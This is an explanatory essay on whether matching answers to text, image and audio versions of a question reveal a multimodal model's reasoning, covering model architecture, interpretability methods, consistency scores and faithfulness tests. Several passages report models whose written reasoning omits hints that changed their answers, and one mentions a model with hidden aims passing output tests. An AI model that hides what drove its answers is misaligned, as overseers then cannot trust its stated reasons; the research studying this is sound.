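# Whether consistent answers across text, images and audio reveal how multimodal models reason

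## Multimodal models and the question of what their answers reveal

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts information in more than one form, or modality, such as text, images or sound, and answers questions about it. The same information can often be presented in several modalities, so a researcher can ask one question in two forms and compare the answers. Some researchers think this comparison reveals how the model decides, while others think it shows only whether two outputs match. Because comparing answers is easy and requires no access to the model's internals, the dispute matters for transparency claims, which are statements by a developer, researcher or auditor that people can know how or why a model decides.

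Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, on school math questions like "What value of x makes 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3| true?" The model received each question once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words and symbols. The bars stand for absolute value, so the right-hand side is 14 and x is 5. If the model answers 5 both times, its answers are consistent. If it answers −9 to the picture, it may have missed the bars and solved 2x + 4 = −14, but the answer alone does not establish that. On a sample of 50 such questions, GPT-4V answered 44 percent correctly as text and 24 percent as images. The prompts demanded an answer with no steps because a model allowed to write out its working can first copy the picture into text and then solve the text, which makes the two versions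 of the question effectively the same.

The gap has narrowed since GPT-4V but has not closed. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on systems of linear equations presented as text, as an image, or as a mixture of the two. The equations used only digits and the letters A to E, which are easy to recognise, and each model was asked to transcribe the image as a check. GPT-5-mini solved 98.7 percent of the systems as text and 97.3 percent as images, but its answers agreed across all three versions on only 91.9 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, transcribed nearly every image perfectly but still fell from 87.2 percent on text to 75.2 percent on images. Misread symbols therefore cannot fully explain the gap, which appeared even though these models were free to write out their steps. Another possible explanation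 is the way such models are built.

### From picture or sound to answer

A typical multimodal model is built around a language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Software splits typed text into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers that the network can calculate with. An image has no text to split, so it has to be converted into vectors differently. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which it calls an "adapter" architecture. An encoder, usually a separate network trained earlier, cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors. An adapter then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the image and word vectors as one sequence and generates the answer.

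The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how one widely used family of models handles images. Its adapter is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual vectors into a single vector of the same length as the language model's own. The team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for sound. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch carries from moment to moment, and an audio encoder produces one vector for about every 160 milliseconds. A ten-second spoken question becomes about sixty vectors. A single language model then processes the text, audio and images as "a unified sequence of representations", in the report's words.

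This design suggests that one reasoning process serves every input, because the same network, with the same parameters, does the last and largest part of the computation. The order of training also suggests this. In the first stage of training Qwen3-VL, the developers adjusted only the adapter and left the encoder and language model unchanged, so the adapter could improve only by producing vectors that the language model could already use. If a picture of an equation reaches the language model in a form it can handle like text, one might expect the model to solve the equation the same way from there on.

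That expectation may be right for some models and tasks, but the design does not guarantee it. One network can use different parts of itself for different inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found that the parts responsible for matched text and image tasks overlapped by only 18 percent on average. Models can also process images and text differently from the start. Qwen3-VL adds extra visual vectors from intermediate stages of its encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, which it does not do for typed text. In many multimodal models, image and text vectors also occupy different regions of the space they are supposed to share, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

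A model that can answer a question about an image may not be able to answer it when the same content comes as text. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and asked models to count the shapes of each kind from either the program or the finished drawing. The program fully specifies the drawing, but its lines are in shuffled order, so a model has to work out from coordinates which edges belong together and at what angles they meet. The models, from the Qwen2.5 and Pixtral families, did far better with the drawing, the reverse of the usual pattern with equations. With the program, they did no better than the text-only language models they were built from, which suggests that their ability to count shapes in a picture did not help them when the same shapes came as code.

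Singh and colleagues call such a model weakly multimodal, meaning that it amounts to "separate input pipelines that share a decoder" (the decoder is the language model). A strongly multimodal model would use visual representations even for a problem given in words. The evidence covers two model families and one artificial task. The researchers also found that training can reduce the separation. When they trained a model to produce, from the program, the internal vectors it would have had with the drawing, its counts from the program became substantially more accurate.

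Removing the encoder does not settle the question either. Some newer models feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched series of models with and without an encoder and compared them. In the models without one, the early layers of the language model took over the encoder's work on images, while text processing barely changed. The network had developed a specialised stage for images without being designed to have one.

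### Terms for the inside of a model

A neural network turns input into output through stages of calculation called *layers*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the network as a chain, aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where a₀ is the input, aₗ is the internal activity after layer l, and the activity after the last layer is the output. Layer 12, for example, works on what layer 11 produced and passes its result to layer 13.

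A *representation* is the vector a model uses to encode an input at a given layer and position. For example, after layer 12 the model has one vector at the position of the typed "4" in 2x + 4, and others at the positions of the image patches that show the same "4". A researcher can measure how close these vectors are to each other.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from these vectors. Singh and colleagues trained probes to predict how many rectangles a drawing program would draw, from zero to eight. The probes used a layer's activity while the model processed the program. They did better than chance and better than identical probes on a network with random parameters, so the activity carried some information about the shapes. Visual training had not added to this information. Joshi and colleagues stress that even when a probe can recover a property from the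 activity, the model may not use it.

Researchers test whether a model uses information in its internal activity with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to that activity. Suppose a model is solving 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3|, and a researcher replaces the vector at the "4" with the corresponding vector from a run on 2x + 6 = |−17 + 3|. If the answer changes from 5 to 4, the vector there affects the result. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe can provide, but it applies to the conditions tested and does not prove that the researcher has found the mechanism or that no others exist.

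A *circuit* is a small set of components that carry out a particular task. The components may be single neurons or attention heads, which move information from one position in the sequence to another. The heads and neurons that a model needs to complete sums such as 56 + 14 would form its circuit for two-number arithmetic. Researchers find circuits largely by intervening on components to estimate how much the answer depends on each one.

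### Answer, process and reason

The simplest thing to check is whether the model answers 5 both when given the equation as text and when given it as a picture. Anyone who can send the model a question can find out.

A model's process is how it reached its answer. Suppose one system solves an equation by working out the right-hand side, subtracting 4 and halving the result, while another tries small whole numbers until one fits. Both answer 5, and they will keep agreeing until they are given an equation whose solution is a fraction, which the second will fail to solve. Nobody could predict that failure from their earlier answers alone. A model's process also may not resemble a human one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like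 the hours on a clock. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

The reason concerns one particular answer, such as why the model gave 5 and not −9. It may have done so because of the bars around −17 + 3, and a researcher can test this by deleting the bars and asking again. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a general class of problems, and different lines of research address the two questions. Knowing the general method does not always explain a given answer, since a model with a sound method for absolute values may still get a particular answer right through a lucky mistake. Claims about single cases can also be the hardest to check. Joshi and colleagues give their highest difficulty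 ranking to claims about what a specific answer would have been if the model's internal activity had been different, and they consider most such claims unverifiable without carefully controlled data.

Many models will give a reason for an answer if asked. Whether that reason is "faithful" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. In one sense, a *faithful explanation* reflects the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes this definition from earlier work and contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. If a model replies 5 and adds "the bars turn −14 into 14", its explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the bars played that part in the model's calculation.

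*Circuit faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance on a task that a circuit keeps when researchers disable everything else. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for a chosen wrong one. If M is that gap for the full model, D the gap with all components disabled, and C the gap with only the circuit active, circuit faithfulness is (C − D) / (M − D). For example, if M is 10, D is 0 and C is 8, the circuit scores 0.8, about the level Nikankin and colleagues require to accept a circuit as sufficient. A high score means that researchers have found the parts that matter for the task, but they may still not know what those parts do, and without that they can't give a faithful explanation of the answer.

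Comparing a model's replies to the typed and the pictured equation provides evidence about its answers, but inferring the process behind them requires a further premise. Jacovi and Goldberg call one version of this premise the Prediction Assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They list it among the assumptions that existing tests rely on and leave its merits for others to discuss. The two imaginary equation-solvers show why it needs discussion, at least if one extends it from a single model to a comparison between two systems, or between two routes through the same network.

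Much of that discussion began with written explanations from text-only models, and the arguments apply to images and audio only by extension. Zhang and colleagues, who did write about modalities, hold that the pattern of agreement across them reveals a model's reasoning and so makes the model more transparent. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests which compare outputs measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. If so, equal answers to the typed and the pictured equation would show that the outputs match, but not how the model computed them. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that when a change to the input shifts the output, this shows that the model's reasoning depends on what changed. On this view, comparisons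 across modalities are limited but real evidence.

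## The case that agreement across modalities reveals reasoning

Zhang and colleagues make their claim about transparency in a short ethics statement at the end of their paper on GPT-4V. They write that comparing responses across modalities gives insight into how models decide and the "rationale behind their actions". The rest of the paper contains an argument for this claim, which goes from matched answers to internal reasoning and then to transparency.

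The argument began as an analogy with people who speak two languages. Four of the same researchers had published an earlier version in *Lost in Translation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They borrowed from linguistics the idea of a compound bilingual, a person whose two languages draw on one shared inner representation. Such people usually grew up with both languages. Most people who learn a second language later in life process it in a separate system, are better at one language than the other, and switch between them by a slow kind of translation. The researchers treated text and images as two languages and asked which sort of bilingual GPT-4V resembled.

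In one of their examples, a user asks in Chinese for a picture of a red-crowned crane, a bird, and receives a picture of a construction crane. The Chinese word can only mean the bird, but the English word "crane" can mean either, so the mistake is easy to explain if the system went through English and hard to explain if it worked directly from the Chinese. An output can therefore be evidence of the process that produced it, provided that one process makes the output much more likely than another. The question is whether different answers to the same equation, typed and pictured, are evidence of this kind.

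### The definition and the score

Zhang and colleagues describe a task as a piece of data d and a question q. The data might be a table of numbers and the question a request for the sum of two cells. They write d_a for the data in modality a, such as text. A converter K turns d_a into the same data in modality b, such as a picture. The conversion is information-preserving if it keeps everything needed to answer q, so that the correct answer stays the same. The model is a function M, which takes data and a question and returns an answer. A model has cross-modal consistency between a and b if

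M(d_a, q) = M(K(d_a), q)

for all data and all questions. Under this strict definition, one pair of different answers makes a model inconsistent. To measure how close a model comes, the researchers use a consistency score for each task t:

C_t = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

Here n is the number of matched questions, and cᵢ is 1 if the two answers to question i are the same and 0 if they differ. A model that gives the same answer to 45 of 50 matched questions scores 0.9. *Lost in Translation* had used a looser rule that counted two answers as consistent if both were right or both were wrong.

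Comparing answers across modalities works only if the converter preserves the content of each question. If a picture of 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3| lost the absolute value bars, the correct answer would change and a disagreement would reveal nothing about the model. The researchers used typesetting software and screenshots to turn text into images, character recognition to turn images into text, and people to check each converted item. They accept that some tasks have no converter that preserves everything relevant. For example, a transcript of an angry voice may lose the anger.

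The equation describes only the model's inputs and outputs. In the paper's illustration of the concept, a consistent model also "applies the same internal reasoning to task instances with identical information". This claim about process does not follow from the definition, and the experiment was meant to connect the two.

### What GPT-4V did

The school-level equations were one of seven tasks. The researchers drew 50 items at random for each task except the table task, which had only 30 tables. In the image versions, the question was inside the picture, with no typed text alongside it.

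| Task | Accuracy as text | Accuracy as image | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level equations | 44% | 24% | 72% |
| College-level calculus | 62% | 28% | 62% |
| Logic questions | 64% | 44% | 64% |
| Reading comprehension | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| Table sums | 93% | 3% | 10% |
| Math word problems | 40% | 36% | 92% |
| Following arrows between colours | 34% | 28% | 67% |

The gap between the text and image versions was largest for table sums. One item showed a grid of nine numbers and asked for the sum of two cells in the top row, 4.722 and 7.610. The text version gave the same grid as typesetting code, which most people would find harder to read than the picture. GPT-4V solved 28 of the 30 tables from the code and one of the 30 from the pictures. In the arrows task, the image showed coloured circles, each with one arrow to another, and the text listed the same arrows in shuffled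 order. The model had to work out where it would be after following the arrows for a given number of steps, and it did badly with both versions.

*Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports a similar test on much newer models, which had to find six specified facts in a larger set and add them up. With extended thinking turned off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.5 percent from text and 100 percent from a legible picture of the same text. Its 14 errors on text were small arithmetic slips. This reverses the gap found in GPT-4V, so that model's weakness with pictures of numbers does not hold for multimodal models in general. The argument that Zhang and colleagues built on that weakness is still in use.

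### Ruling out bad eyesight

A model that cannot read an image will answer questions about it badly, however well it reasons. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4V to extract the exact content of each image in the five tasks with large gaps in accuracy between modalities. It correctly transcribed 98 percent of the logic questions, 98 percent of the reading passages and all of the tables. They conclude that the gap in accuracy on these tasks is due "solely to the model's internal reasoning processes for each modality".

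The equations were harder to read. GPT-4V correctly transcribed 68 percent of the school-level pictures and 76 percent of the calculus pictures. At school level, consistency was 70 percent on the pictures it had read correctly and 75 percent on those it had misread. For calculus, the scores were 66 and 58 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that misreading does not drive the disagreement. But the transcription rates leave only 16 misread pictures at school level and 12 in calculus, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

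Even a perfect transcription doesn't prove that a wrong answer came from faulty reasoning, because GPT-4V transcribed the table in reply to one request and added the numbers in reply to another. A model can copy out a grid cell by cell and still fail to find the third cell of the top row when asked for the answer directly. Whether that is a failure of reading or of reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined. But the transcription does show that the information was available to the model in principle, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the picture was illegible.

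### Describing the picture first

The researchers then tried to close the gap with a two-step prompt, which they call Vision-Depicting-Prompting. The model first describes the image in words, then answers the question using both the description and the image. The description adds no information that wasn't already in the image.

| Task | Image accuracy, direct prompt | Image accuracy, two-step prompt | Consistency, direct prompt | Consistency, two-step prompt |
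|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level equations | 24% | 48% | 72% | 72% |
| College-level calculus | 28% | 50% | 62% | 76% |
| Logic questions | 44% | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| Reading comprehension | 74% | 98% | 74% | 98% |
| Table sums | 3% | 93% | 10% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues take the improvement as support for their view that GPT-4V reasons differently in each modality. They argue that the model is biased towards language, and that text triggers a reasoning ability that an image with the same content does not. The table sums fit this view well, because the model could read the numbers and add them, and it did both once it had written them down.

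The school-level equations fit this explanation less well. Accuracy on the images doubled and passed accuracy on text, yet the two sets of answers agreed no more often than before. If describing the image led the model to process the problem as it does typed text, agreement should have risen. Misread equations may partly explain why it didn't. The two-step prompt also let the model write something before answering, which the direct prompts had forbidden, so modality wasn't the only difference. A fairer comparison would have given the text version an extra step too.

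Later tests of similar prompts had mixed results. van Sprang and colleagues told models to transcribe an image before solving it and considered only the questions the models had read correctly. GPT-5-mini improved on many of the tasks, but DeepSeek-VL2-Small, an open Chinese model, lost about 13 points on general-knowledge questions. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced some of the concepts in a question with images and found that the prompting strategies it tried did not reduce the gap, although models trained to reason had a smaller gap to begin with. The large effect on GPT-4V's table sums therefore does not establish that models in general reason better once they have put an image into words.

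*Lost in Translation* found much lower consistency on math word problems than the 2024 study did. GPT-4V solved 96 percent of them as text and 54 percent as images, with a consistency score of 58 percent. The 2024 study drew its word problems from the same collection and found 40 and 36 percent, with a consistency score of 92 percent. The sample word problems in *Lost in Translation* do not forbid written steps, so a likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4V worked through the typed problems when allowed to and did so less often with the images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes this behaviour in later models, which wrote much shorter responses to images and skipped the step-by-step calculation. This would be a real difference in process between the modalities, but a shallower one than separate internal representations, since the model might reason in the same way whenever it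 wrote the steps out.

### The argument as a series of premises

Put together, the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The text and image versions of each question contain the same information needed to answer it. The researchers checked this by hand for every converted item.
2. GPT-4V often gives different answers to the two versions. They measured this directly.
3. GPT-4V can read the images. They tested this on five tasks, and it held almost without exception on three of them.
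4. If the information is the same and the model can read it, different answers must come from different internal reasoning. They did not test this.
5. GPT-4V therefore keeps a "relatively independent" internal representation of reasoning for each modality. They did not examine the model's internal activity, which OpenAI does not make available, and offer the two-step prompt as indirect support.
6. A model that gives the same answers in every modality applies the same internal reasoning to them. They did not test this, and their one model was inconsistent.
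7. Knowing whether a model reasons alike across modalities gives insight into how and why it decides, and so makes it more transparent. They did not test this either.

The claim that different answers must come from different reasoning depends on ruling out every other explanation. Zhang and colleagues consider missing information and illegible pictures but not, for example, chance. They set GPT-4V to a fairly low temperature, which limits random variation in its answers but need not remove it, and they do not report how often it gave the same answer when asked the same typed question twice. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement behind a consistency score of 72 percent is due to the change of modality. A gap as large as the one on table sums is very unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the smaller disagreements could be.

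If different answers show different reasoning, then a model that reasons identically about both versions will give the same answers. It doesn't follow that matching answers show identical reasoning, as the two imaginary equation-solvers illustrated, but an auditor would need that to be true to treat a high score as good news. The experiment doesn't support this claim, because a study of an inconsistent model can't show what consistency in another model would mean. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, consider final answers a poor guide to how models compute them. This objection applies to inferences from both differing and matching answers.

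The inference that GPT-4V has "relatively independent" representations is the least secure of those about the model itself. Two processes can share most of their parts and still give different answers because they differ in one. For example, a slightly misplaced vector from the image encoder could cause an error in an otherwise shared calculation. The bilingual analogy provides no evidence that uneven performance goes with separate systems in a neural network. It makes separation seem the natural reading because the two often go together in people.

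### Later versions of the argument

Researchers have continued to draw conclusions about reasoning from outputs, often with better data. In *XModBench*, a test that includes audio, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that a model with stable predictions across modalities is thereby "demonstrating reasoning over shared semantic representations". They also cite Zhang and colleagues as defining a consistent model as one that uses the same internal reasoning, which replaces the equation with its gloss. Van Sprang and colleagues modelled their score on C_t and concluded from it that none of their 15 models "reason consistently". *Exploring and Evaluating Multimodal Knowledge Reasoning Consistency of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) treats the link as a hypothesis, proposing that the wording of a prompt can break the model's path of reasoning and so make its answers inconsistent.

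Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, object that a screenshot of typed words mainly tests whether a model can recognise symbols. They extend the argument to fields that already have two notations, such as chess, where a position can be a picture of the board or a line of letters and digits, and chemistry, where a molecule can be a diagram or a string. An expert chemist who prefers the diagram can still work from the string, perhaps by sketching the structure first, and they argue that an intelligent model should manage the same. None of their 21 models came close, and the highest agreement was 63 percent, from GPT-5-mini. They take the low figures to suggest that models differ substantially in how they process the two forms. But their error analysis traces the main failures to perception, both of the images and of the text, where tokenization splits the notation in unhelpful places.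 The argument assumes that a model can read both versions. When it can't, as often happens on these questions, low agreement is weak evidence about reasoning.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, deal with reading more carefully than anyone before them. They gave models 500 math problems as text, as pictures of the text, and as the model's own transcription of the picture, which they fed back to it as text. They could then split the gap into two parts:

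text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

Each term is the model's accuracy on that version. The first bracket is the accuracy lost to misreading, and the second is the accuracy lost by working from the picture instead of the model's own transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5 percent of the problems as text, 76.4 percent from its transcriptions and 70.9 percent as images, so it lost no accuracy to misreading. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 50.9, 52.9 and 39.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues could show only that GPT-4V was able to copy a picture, but Lau and colleagues show that the copy was good enough to solve the problem. However, a model may read a picture less carefully when solving a problem than when told to transcribe it.

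They also report that 92 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to pictures came on problems it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model transcribed 97 percent of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were given as text. Their results for newer models matter more. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini-3.6-Flash's accuracy fell from 82.0 percent with text to 77.8 with images, and Gemma4-31B's fell from 76.1 to 66.0. The gap on the math problems was only two or three points, so it has shrunk on easier material but persists on harder material.

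Lau and colleagues call this pattern a failure of "reasoning access," meaning that the model has one capable reasoning process, built largely on text, which images do not fully engage. Zhang and colleagues inferred instead that each modality has its own reasoning. A gap between text and image accuracy fits both accounts, even when the model demonstrably can read the image. To support their account, Lau and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on problems it had solved as text but failed as images, then inserted the copy's visual representations into the original. The original's accuracy on images rose from 70.9 to 75.2 percent, which suggests that its failures came partly from how it represented the images.

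The most careful use of matching answers as evidence comes from research on speech. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared models that take in audio directly with two-part systems built on the same language model, in which a separate program first transcribes the speech. Billa warns that similar overall accuracy does not imply similar processing, and so compares the systems' mistakes. Two systems that reason separately can both reach the right answer, but they are less likely to make the same error. When the speech model Ultravox and its matched two-part system both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong topics, they would have matched 33 percent of the time.

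Billa calls such shared errors the "key signature of a shared reasoning pathway". Sharing errors more often than chance would predict is not enough to show this, since some wrong answers are plausible to almost any model. For example, a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft looks like business news even if the official label is science and technology. But Billa also found that speech models shared fewer errors with two-part systems when those systems were built on a different language model. Plausible wrong answers alone would not produce that difference. This brings the evidence closer to the crane example, in which the particular mistake pointed to a particular route. Billa also looked for evidence beyond the answers. In Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, words of the transcript appeared in the internal activity while the models processed speech, and erasing information about the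 text showed that the models needed it to do their tasks.

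## The case that output tests show only matching outputs

Billa examined the internals of speech models because similar answers alone could not establish a shared process. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that without examining a model's internals, nobody can say whether its explanation of an answer is faithful. They criticize a group of tests that other researchers had presented as measures of faithfulness. These tests change something a text-only model has read or written and check what happens to its output. Comparing answers to the same question across modalities has the same design, so the argument is relevant to that comparison too.

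### What faithfulness requires

Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to show why an explanation should reflect the process behind an answer and not merely sound convincing. The judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may act on reasoning that the model never carried out.

Faithfulness in this sense is hard to check. People can't judge it by reading an explanation, because they would already need to know how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether the explanation is useful doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the answers with more sensible-looking highlights will make better decisions,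 although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that if faithfulness is a match between an explanation and a process, a test that never examines the process can't measure it. They add that access to the process would still leave a question open, because nobody has worked out how far the parameters behind an answer may differ from those behind its explanation before the explanation stops being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to match the process perfectly, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask for a graded measure instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

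### Two tests that compare outputs

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual edits test. In one example, a model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and must decide whether this implies or contradicts the sentence "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers insert the word "blue" before "suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains that "A man is not a tall person." The explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the inserted word, which changed the answer. On one set of common-sense questions, the researchers found such an insertion for up to 59 percent of the questions.

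They acknowledge a gap in the inference. Inserting "blue" might draw the model's attention to another part of the text, which then determines the answer. An explanation that leaves out "blue" could then be accurate. They suspect this is rare but did not check.

Miles Turpin and colleagues devised the biasing features test, also in 2023. The user suggests an answer, and the model fails if it adopts the suggestion but its written reasoning doesn't mention doing so. Parcalabescu and Frank tried the test with a question asking which statement defies common sense, that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. With no suggestion, the chat version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly chose the mountains. When the user suggested the ocean, the model again wrote reasoning that led to the mountains and called this the best answer, but it then gave the ocean as its final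 choice and so failed the test.

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, passed. Its first answer was the ocean, which was wrong, and its written reasoning was a list of questions such as "What is the problem?" When the user suggested the mountains, GPT-2 produced the same list and the same wrong answer. Because the suggestion had no effect, there was nothing for the explanation to leave out. GPT-2 passed this test at least 99 percent of the time on all five tasks that Parcalabescu and Frank used, but these scores reflect its insensitivity to hints and give no information about its explanations.

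Even when a capable model passes, the result is provisional, since the next edit might expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare these tests to hours of police questioning, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector, which picks up signs that a suspect cannot easily suppress. They worry most about a model that has hidden aims but still gives consistent answers.

Failing a test is not conclusive either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and collected many explanations for each question. Given 16 attempts, the small model Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90 percent of cases. But extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a line of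 metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the correct options. Incompleteness therefore seems to explain some omissions, but probably not all.

A model's stated reasons may also be less complete for a picture than for a text. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two outlined objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They put hints either in the typed question or in the photograph, for example by writing a suggested answer on it or thickening one outline. In models trained to reason, the stated reasoning referred to typed hints more often than visual ones, and almost never to the thicker outline, even when that outline had influenced the answer.

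### The same argument for a change of modality

Suppose a researcher replaces a typed equation with a picture of it and checks that the answer is still 5. The model need not explain its answers. Instead, the researcher treats the matching answers as evidence that the model reasons the same way in both cases. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies fully here, because answers can match or differ whether the processes behind them are the same or different.

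| | Same process | Different process |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | The model copies the pictured equation into text, solves it as it would the typed one, and gets 5 both times | Two versions of a model both deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because it takes Berlin to be the capital and the other London |
| **Different answer** | The model assigns the same probabilities to 5 and −9 both times, but random sampling picks a different one | The model works through the typed equation but guesses at the pictured one |

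The Paris case comes from *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which changed the facts models relied on, mostly by stating false ones in the prompt. In another case, a model has to count the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The right answer is 2, but a model that has learned to class countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers 2. The researchers created these differences deliberately, and they compared versions of a model rather than modalities. But Nikankin and colleagues found low overlap between the circuits for text and image tasks, which suggests that a model can also reach matching answers through different processes without any tampering.

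Cases where the answers differ are harder to classify, because a model may answer a question about a picture wrongly after misreading the picture, and it isn't obvious whether reading counts as part of the process. The example with random sampling avoids this difficulty. Parcalabescu and Frank make the general point that a model could use the same parameters and still contradict itself.

Matching answers therefore rule out the bottom row of the table but don't establish which column is right. They can still be evidence for one column if different processes would rarely have produced the same answer, as with the mistakes that Billa's systems shared. Parcalabescu and Frank have shown that agreement can't prove a common process, but they haven't shown that it is no evidence of one. Siegel and colleagues make a related reply about edits that do change the answer.

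The argument also depends on how it defines faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Under that definition, outputs are the right thing to test. But an explanation could then count as faithful because it predicts behaviour well, whatever happened inside the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg's definition was meant to rule that out.

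### Whether consistency is necessary

Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) gives the reasoning for why it is necessary: if a model's behaviour conflicts with its explanation, it must have reached its answer in some other way. For example, if a model claims to have ignored the user's suggestion but changes its answer whenever the suggestion changes, its claim is false. This reasoning is convincing when an answer is compared with its own explanation, except when the explanation is incomplete.

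A model can give inconsistent answers in two modalities and still explain each one faithfully. Suppose it answers 5 to the typed equation and explains that the bars turn −14 into 14, so 2x is 10. Shown a picture of the equation, it answers −9 and explains that the right-hand side is −14, so 2x is −18. Both explanations may describe exactly what it did. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions, the explanations should differ, since different decisions on similar inputs are supposed to come from different reasoning. Identical explanations for 5 and −9 would be more suspicious. Balasubramanian and colleagues raise a similar objection for text, noting that language models often hold inconsistent beliefs and may still explain each of them faithfully.

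If a model applied one fixed process to the content of a question regardless of its form, and chance played no part, its answers would always match across modalities, so a single mismatch would refute that claim. A low consistency score is therefore evidence against a uniform process, but not against the model's explanations. An auditor would be mistaken to judge a model's stated reasons only by whether its answers to text and images match. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same point about self-explanation in general: a model could pass every behavioural test even if its explanation never draws on the cause of its answer, and could fail such tests even if its explanation does.

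### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two profiles. It compares more than the final outputs, and it does not edit the question's wording. The idea is that a model whose answer depended on the bars should also depend on them when it explains that answer.

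The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the n input tokens, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to its output. Let val(S) be that probability when the model sees only the tokens in a set S and the rest are masked. The contribution of token j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

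where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. In words, φⱼ is the average change in probability when token j joins the tokens already visible, over every order in which the tokens could appear.

In an invented example, the equation has just two parts, the numbers and the bars. The model gives the answer 5 a probability of 0.1 when it sees neither part, 0.2 with the numbers alone, 0.1 with the bars alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the numbers raises the probability by 0.1 if they come first and by 0.8 if they come second, so their average contribution is 0.45. The bars add 0 or 0.7, so their average is 0.35. The two averages add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

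The remaining steps turn these values into a score:

1. Divide each contribution by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that long and short outputs are comparable. The numbers get 0.56 and the bars 0.44.
2. Calculate the same ratios for every token of the explanation and average them.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two sets of ratios, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

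If the explanation's ratios were 0.5 for the numbers and −0.5 for the bars, meaning the bars made its wording less likely, CC-SHAP would be 0.12. Real inputs have too many subsets to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample about twice as many subsets as there are tokens.

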